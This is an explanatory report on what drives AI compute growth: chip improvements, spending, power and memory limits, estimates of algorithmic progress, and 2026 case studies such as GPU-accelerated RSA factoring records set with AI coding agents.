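The first row is whatever growth the other four do not explain, so it includes every other design change. The sources of growth also depend on one another. Matrix units take up space that denser transistors freed, and smaller transistors use less energy, which lets more of them work at once. Even so, the H100 needs 700 watts, compared with 300 for the P100.

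The H100 also costs about six times as much, which offsets much of its extra speed. Epoch AI calculates that it does 17 times as much computation per dollar. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain would be only about eightfold.

Larger packages became more important in the next generation. A Blackwell GPU joins two large pieces of silicon and has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as an H100. Both chips use versions of the same process node, so the transistors are hardly any smaller. In Nvidia's GB200 system, each Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers, nearly matching the increase in transistors. The GB200 also costs more, so by Epoch AI's measure it offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar.

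Shorter number formats will probably contribute less in future. AI has already gone from 32-bit formats to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains had been used up by 2025. Developers have also taken three to four years to adopt a new format widely.

This improvement came from making silicon transistors smaller, arranging them better and putting more of them in each package. All 24 chips in the price-performance data use silicon transistors, so none of the improvement came from carbon nanotubes. None of the chips does its main arithmetic with memristors or light.

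### When longer training runs stop helping

Training for longer increases compute without new chips, but there is a limit to how long is worthwhile. A developer who starts later can use better hardware and methods, and may overtake one who started earlier.

Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date. A training run that lasts T years must start T years before that date. If hardware and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the run's effective compute is proportional to T / g^T, which is highest when T = 1 / ln g.

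Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and methods by a factor of three, so g, their product, is 4.05. The best length is 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the rates gives a range of about 6 to 14 months.

On current trends, the largest runs would reach the limit on training time around May 2027, though it could be as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. Without the 1.4-fold annual growth in training time, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

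### Packaging and memory

AI developers cannot always buy more chips, even when they have the money. According to Epoch AI, the main bottleneck in chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025 was a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC uses it to connect the processor to its high-bandwidth memory through a thin layer of silicon.

Memory then became the bigger problem, and by late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on production. An executive at Micron, one of the three main manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory, called the shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the processor silicon's share stayed at about 13–14%.

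In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced processor silicon, according to Epoch AI. Manufacturers could therefore switch some silicon production from phones and other products to AI, but almost no packaging or memory capacity was left to switch. A new transistor that made the processor cheaper would not fix either shortage.

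Bengio and colleagues say that chip plants also take three to five years to build. They still expect chip production to keep up with the largest training runs until 2030 if investment continues, partly because one company can take a bigger share of the world's chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that share cannot keep growing forever. If they start at 20% and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the industry's. For the whole industry's computing power to quadruple each year, companies would have to more than double their capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

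Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Electricity

More efficient chips have not reduced total electricity use, because companies install new chips faster than efficiency improves. Epoch AI finds that power consumption per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, so doubling spending on chips also roughly doubles the electricity needed to run them.

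Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that this would reach about 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). That is about 16% growth a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or roughly 386 TWh, enough to supply 44 gigawatts continuously for a year.

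Bengio and colleagues say the largest training runs alone could need 4–16 gigawatts in 2030. They think the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so they do not expect electricity to stop the growth before the end of the decade. The IEA is more cautious about the industry as a whole, citing delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of power equipment. It says planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can now support.

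OpenAI's growth shows how soon such limits could matter. If its data centres continued to triple their power each year, they would reach about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, more than the IEA's projected increase for all AI facilities by 2030. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its growth would already have slowed to about 2.5 times a year.

If the number of chips grew more slowly, better chips would account for a larger share of the growth in computing. For example, if spending on training grew only 1.5 times a year while performance per dollar continued to rise 1.49 times, the gain in performance per dollar would account for about half the growth. Compute would then grow about 2.2 times a year instead of five.

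## How much have algorithms contributed compared with computing power?

Developers can also build better models with the same computing power by improving how they train them. By a common estimate, the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, while the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold. On those figures, algorithms supply about 40% of the growth in effective compute. However, the estimate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and recent experiments suggest that some of the gains appeared only because developers were training much larger models.

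### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers describe a better training method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 8 × 10^20 FLOP to train a model to a certain accuracy and a new one needs 2 × 10^20, the gain is 4.

The gain may depend on the size of the training run. To reach a higher accuracy, the old method might need 8 × 10^22 FLOP and the new one 8 × 10^21, a tenfold gain. In that case, anyone who gives a single figure for the gain has to say which level of performance it applies to.

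For language models, "the same result" usually means the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss never falls to zero because text isn't perfectly predictable.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured algorithmic gains directly in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained open-source versions of well-known image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures.

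By 2019, the EfficientNet network could reach that level with 44 times less compute. It needed 1/22 as many passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. The original version of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how fast chips improve, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

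The result depends partly on how long AlexNet trained. It went through its training images 90 times but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44.

The method also leaves out progress made before any program reaches a given level of performance. The count starts with AlexNet, so it excludes the advances that made AlexNet better than earlier programs. Hernandez and Brown think this makes their figure too low. They suggest that an older game-playing program might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players.

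Gains in language were faster. The transformer of 2017 matched a translation model from 2014 with 61 times less compute.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in training compute by a 25-fold gain from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, which is also used for the hardware shares, algorithms account for 20% of that growth.

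### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Retraining hundreds of old language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers or other researchers had tested them on the same few collections of text. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

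N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by assuming that each parameter and each token became more useful by a fixed percentage every year. The best-fitting rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

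Between 2014 and 2023, that adds up to a gain of about 22,000 times, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Training compute grew about a million-fold, or six orders, over the same period. Algorithms therefore account for 4.3 of the combined 10.3 orders, or 42%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for 2012 to 2023 and puts the growth in compute at seven orders, which lowers the share from algorithms to 4.3 of 11.3, or 38%.

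Both shares depend on the assumptions that progress was steady and that a better method helps small and large models equally. They also count better training data as part of the algorithms, because the formula cannot separate the two. The figure of 22,000 comes from extending the trend over the whole period, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000.

Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor had reduced the models' prediction errors. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, algorithms contributed only 5–40% of the improvement and scaling 60–95%. Algorithms supplied about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Spending on compute had risen sharply by then, so the share from algorithms could fall even if they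 were improving as fast as before.

In some fields, researchers can compare algorithms and hardware more directly. Ho and colleagues describe a test with SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so software and hardware had improved by similar amounts. The equivalent test for AI would mean training a decade-old design with today's compute, which would be expensive and produce a poor model.

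### Whitfill's objection

The models in such a dataset are not a random sample, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can distort the result in either direction. If developers with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the methods' contribution to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the formula overestimates it.

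Whitfill found a possible sign of the second problem in the constant β, which describes how much adding data reduces the loss. In experiments that kept the method fixed, β was about 0.37, so doubling the data would cut the part of the loss that depends on data by 23%. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, which implies a cut of less than 3%. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing a yearly improvement by β, so using 0.37 instead would reduce the rate to about one-ninth of their estimate.

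A ninefold correction seems too large. If it applied to the whole rate of 2.8 times a year, the gain would be only about 12% a year, or roughly threefold in ten years. Direct experiments have found much larger gains, including the 61-fold gain in translation in three years. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data.

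Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate was 45% a year. The statistical method's estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93% when better methods and more data were moderately correlated, either positively or negatively. Among other remedies, Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers choose the method each model uses.

### Changing one component at a time

In experiments of this kind, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation. They measured how much compute each resulting model needed to bring its loss down to 5.3, the lowest level that all the models reached.

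| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a suitable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how to change the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Records the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Modifies each neuron's total | 1.17 |
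| Newer learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the changes to the weights are | less than 1.05 |

The individual gains are small, and they overlap. The researchers compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary of it forward. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. When the researchers trained the two complete designs, the gain was only 7.9-fold.

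Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among four changes made to the transformer since 2017. The gains from each change alone multiply to 3.55, but the loss from reversing all four at once was only a factor of 1.33. They suggest that the parts of a design suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern network does more harm than its age alone would explain. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the Model T did.

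Some innovations are hard to test in small models, so the team took estimates from other studies: factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for tokenizers, which divide text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is almost 300 times that total.

### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes. The transformers had from 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, they found that the rest depends on training compute C as follows:

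transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

With ten times as much compute, the transformer's remaining loss falls by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 29 times as much to reach 4.4. On these curves, each tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the transformer's advantage.

Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times. DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model showed that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Following the older rule wastes more compute in very large runs.

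Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The reconstructed gain since the LSTM is 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer that follows the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

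The switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together make up 88% of the total, which is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their own curves could explain the difference.

Measured algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. If developers had invented nothing after the modern transformer and had only trained larger ones each year, it would still have appeared to become about 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. It would have shown no improvement over time compared with an ordinary transformer from the start of the period.

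A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the split between compute and algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, within the range of the experiments, the gain from algorithms could be only about 20 times. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would improve more than that in a decade, by a factor of 32. Of the 3.5 orders of magnitude in the reconstructed total, 1.3 were therefore available to small models, and the other 2.2 needed both the new methods and more compute. If training compute grew by seven orders, the shares are:

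- 67% from compute alone
- 12% from algorithms alone
- 21% from the two together

If chips had stopped improving and budgets had stayed the same, developers would have lost that last 21% as well as the growth in compute. New methods would also have been harder to find, because a method that helps only large models may show little benefit in a small test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have worked on small models and found other improvements. Past data cannot settle this, because compute never stopped growing.

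### How far the experiments can be trusted

The main weakness of the reconstruction is that its models are small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Reaching the 2023 figure requires extrapolating the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute, and nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check them.

Small errors become large over such a distance. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 lies within that range. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, twice the current figure. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in all these tests, so that conclusion is more robust than the total.

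The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed. This supports the finding that progress is slower without growth in scale.

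### Estimates from newer models

Most tests for AI models become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models released far apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To measure the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share their methods and data. On average, ten times as much compute raised capability by 0.39 units.

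Among the most capable models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by about 0.30 units a year. Without better algorithms, developers would have had to multiply their compute by an estimated factor of about six each year to get the same gain. These models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so algorithms supplied slightly more than half of the improvement.

The result depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate the value of compute. The first generation gives a rate of 5 times a year, the second gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assumed that gains are the same at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this.

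A larger study attributes most of the performance at the frontier to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It split the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, into the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own advantage, and anything specific to one model.

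Training compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first part of the period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last part. Between those two parts, shared progress in algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 times a year measured from the middle of each part.

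These shares probably overstate the importance of compute at the real frontier. Mertens and colleagues start their comparison with Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. They report that the compute of the top models in their data rose nearly 5,000-fold. At the usual fivefold growth a year, it would have risen only about 14-fold between the midpoints of the two periods. The 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithms would then make up about 44% of the growth in effective compute, instead of 19%.

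Across all 809 models in the study, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance. DeepSeek used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. Algorithms matter most for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold.

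### Chips, spending and algorithms together

Growth in compute comes from better chips and higher spending. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 17% of the combined growth, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%.

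With Epoch AI's latest rates for price-performance and training cost, and still a rate of 3 for algorithms, better chips account for about 15%, spending for 45% and algorithms for 40%. The rate for algorithms is the least certain of the three. Bengio and colleagues also use 3 but report that the studies are consistent with anything from 2 to 6. As the rate increases across that range, the share from algorithms rises from 30% to 52%, while the share from better chips only falls from 17% to 12%.

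These shares are based on the assumption that the three factors are independent. If much of the gain from algorithms depends on large training runs, part of that gain is also due to better chips, which helped make those runs affordable.

### What estimates of pretraining leave out

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so they provide little evidence about several other sources of progress.

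The contribution of better data is the hardest to separate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer models with those from newer data. For models, they moved from the design of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. For data, they moved from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful text from the whole web. Data contributed more, though Patel and Han warn against simply concluding that work on the models mattered little.

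Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves, but they cite another study's report of a tenfold gain in efficiency from one new dataset. Most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that most software progress might come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. The name makes little difference to the comparison with hardware, because better data still lets a developer get more from the same chips.

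After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes this as partly an algorithmic advance and partly a result of better data, because pretrained models had become good enough to solve some of the problems and could learn from those successes.

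Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to up to ten times more pretraining compute, though the long intermediate steps these models generate raise the cost of inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. A trend that ends in 2023 does not include these gains.

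Web search, the ability to run code and training to follow instructions can all make a model more useful without changing its loss. Other advances save time instead of operations. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up part of the transformer by moving less data to and from memory. In the formula for effective compute, it raises the share of the chip's speed that developers use, so the gain does not show up in a count of FLOP.

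### Why the estimates differ

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The table gives the main estimates as yearly rates. The rates for Mertens et al. and for small models in Gundlach et al. are calculated from the total gains.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year |
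|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Matching AlexNet at image recognition | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Predicting text equally well, from published results | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | 2012–2023 | Matching an LSTM, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | The same comparison for small models | 1.3 times |
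| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Progress shared by all developers on MMLU-Pro | 3.5 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | up to 2025 | Matching the most capable models on a combined scale | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with a level that an earlier model reached | 16 to 60 times |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest rate. For each level of capability, it looks at the model that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. This favours small, highly efficient models and includes improvements made after pretraining. Matching an old result is also easier than reaching a new one, because developers already know that it is possible and can concentrate on using less compute.

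Small models can also learn from the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. Their training compute then leaves out the compute used for the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models for this reason, but still found a higher rate for the most efficient models, about 9 times a year, than for the most capable ones.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, and a rate of 3 times a year that researchers calculated from falling prices. The price-based rate describes the cost of running models, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train them. A developer could cut one without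 changing the other, for instance by training a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

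## What part did hardware play in the AI results of 2025 and 2026?

Individual results show hardware's contribution more directly than growth rates for chips, spending and algorithms, which are averages over many models. Some recent results needed very large numbers of new GPUs, while others came mainly from better code for GPUs that companies already owned.

### The chips behind the leading models

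OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. It was the company's largest training run so far, according to Axios (2026) in *Welcome to the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the hardware was Grace Blackwell systems, which each join 72 GPUs in one rack. He said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later models.

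PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* at one point mistakenly refers to 100,000 server racks instead of GPUs. That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and, at roughly 120 kilowatts per rack, need 12 gigawatts, over six times the power of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. The 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks.

Training compute depends on the speed of the GPUs and the length of the run, as well as the number of GPUs. If the run lasted 100 days with the Blackwell GPUs at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, it would have used about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The same number of H100s would have needed 250 days, because a Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

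OpenAI's earlier models moved from one generation of Nvidia chips to the next. GPT-5.2 used both Blackwell and the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's AI GPUs Used To Train OpenAI's GPT-5.2* (2025). An OpenAI engineer later wrote on X that the company had designed GPT-5.5 for Blackwell chips and used them to train and serve it, according to gentic.news's *GPT-5.5 is a Blackwell native*.

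These statements do not cover the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, probably used Blackwell. Google's Gemini 4 probably used TPUs, since Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on them and also names them in the *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*. The hardware behind Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to infer because Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

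### What the developers credit

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as intended), but gives no separate figure for each. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

European law requires some disclosure of training content, but the categories are broad. In its *EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI ticked the highest of three ranges for text, "More than 10 trillion tokens". The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for a much smaller training run in 2024, which falls in the same range.

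Leading developers rarely publish how many operations a training run used, or how they divided those operations between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They also say little about how much computing their models use to answer hard questions, whether working alone or in teams of agents. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate hardware's share of the improvement in any of these three models.

Some cost savings needed no new chip. Anthropic improved its prompt caching, which stores the results of processing the start of a prompt so that the chip does not repeat the work when the same text is sent again. SiliconANGLE reports that this let Fable 5.1 run typical workloads 25% more cost-efficiently than the previous version, with savings of up to 45% for some agents. Anthropic still wanted more hardware, and reportedly leased $35 billion worth of infrastructure from the cloud company Lambda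 at about the same time.

### Factoring RSA numbers on idle GPUs

The factoring records of September 2026 are easier to analyze because the people involved published their costs. RSA encryption relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the messages. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a factoring challenge.

| Number | Size | Date | Computing used | Time taken |
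|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | early 2020 | 2,700 CPU core-years | a few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | about two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | ten days |

*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) gives the figures for the first record. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition set the second with help from the company's Devin coding agents. Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the third with Claude and published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) gives the cost of the third record.

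All three computations look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For example, to factor 1,649, we can start with 41² and 43², which leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. That means 1,649 divides (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. It shares the factor 17 with 34 and the factor 97 with 194, and 17 × 97 = 1,649.

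The method for large numbers, the number field sieve, is more elaborate but has the same two main stages. Sieving finds many relations like the ones for 41 and 43. Linear algebra then finds which of them multiply to give a square. Sieving is easy to split among chips because they can each search a different range. The linear algebra works on one huge matrix, so the chips must exchange data.

Sieving for RSA-260 produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the resulting matrix had about 656 million rows. According to kjfriedo's Slovak-language report *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, choosing the polynomials that set up the search took 643 GPU-days, sieving took 3,813 and linear algebra took 467. Lu valued the computing at about $414,000.

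Lu used an existing algorithm. He started from CADO-NFS, the free program behind the 2020 record, and moved its most demanding parts to GPUs. The Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. Scientific American's early article *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* mistakenly said that Lu had seemingly used no AI and had presumably tried primes at random. A random search would have been hopeless, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

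#### Without the GPUs

Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. On the same processors, that would be about 8,100 core-years. One GPU running the new code therefore did the work of about 600 CPU cores.

Finishing in two weeks on those CPUs would have taken about 210,000 cores. A large cloud company could supply that many, but they would have cost $1.4–3.6 million, or three to nine times Lu's figure, assuming a price of two to five cents per core-hour. The cost advantage is much smaller than the factor of 600 because a GPU costs far more than a CPU core.

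#### Without the new code

The idle GPUs would have been almost useless for this task with the old CPU software. Researchers had known for years that GPUs could help. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes moving one part of the sieving stage to a GPU. A single GTX 580, a gaming card from 2010, could handle that part for three to ten quad-core CPUs. Lu's version moved much more of the work to GPUs and, by his estimate, made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method.

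Newer GPUs helped too, but less. Paderborn University timed a related factoring program on several GPUs, which isolates the effect of the chip. In *cuda-mpqs*, the 100-digit RSA-100 takes 219 seconds on a Titan RTX from 2018, 140 seconds on an A100 from 2020 and 51 seconds on an H100 from 2022. If Lu used GPUs about as fast as H100s, and his code slowed down by the same factor on A100s, the RSA-260 computation would have taken a little over five weeks on A100s. Nvidia launched the A100 a few months after the RSA-250 record, so suitable chips existed for about six years before anyone broke the record.

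Expert programmers could have written that code without AI, though probably not as quickly. AI agents still need direction in this kind of work. *Quadratic sieve* describes how Lawrence used OpenAI's Codex to build a smaller factoring program for a cheap Nvidia GPU. Codex wrote code well but needed guidance on the analysis.

#### Whether idle computing is free

Lu wrote that the work had "no marginal cost" because it ran on spare computing power that nobody could use for other purposes. A commenter on Hacker News objected that modern chips draw much more power when they are busy, and that data centres must also remove the extra heat. If each GPU drew an extra 700 watts, the work would have used about 82,000 kilowatt-hours of extra electricity, costing $6,600 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. So the marginal cost was not zero, but it was under 2% of the market price of the GPU time.

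There was so much spare capacity because the industry had bought GPUs for AI. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, like the one that trained GPT-6 Astra, provides 4,900 GPU-days in just over an hour.

#### Larger keys

UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* notes that current practice is to use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years, according to the usual formula for the running time of the number field sieve. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also says that ordinary computers can't factor 2,048-bit keys. If the price-performance of chips kept rising 1.49-fold a year, it would take about 60 years to improve by a factor of 35 billion.

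Better methods could shorten that. In November, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) contrasts this with Weis's record, in which Claude helped coordinate computing capacity but did not find a new algorithm.

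### A better way to multiply matrices

Accelerators spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so a faster method could speed up AI. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n means eight times the work. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n means only about 4.8 times the work once n is large enough.

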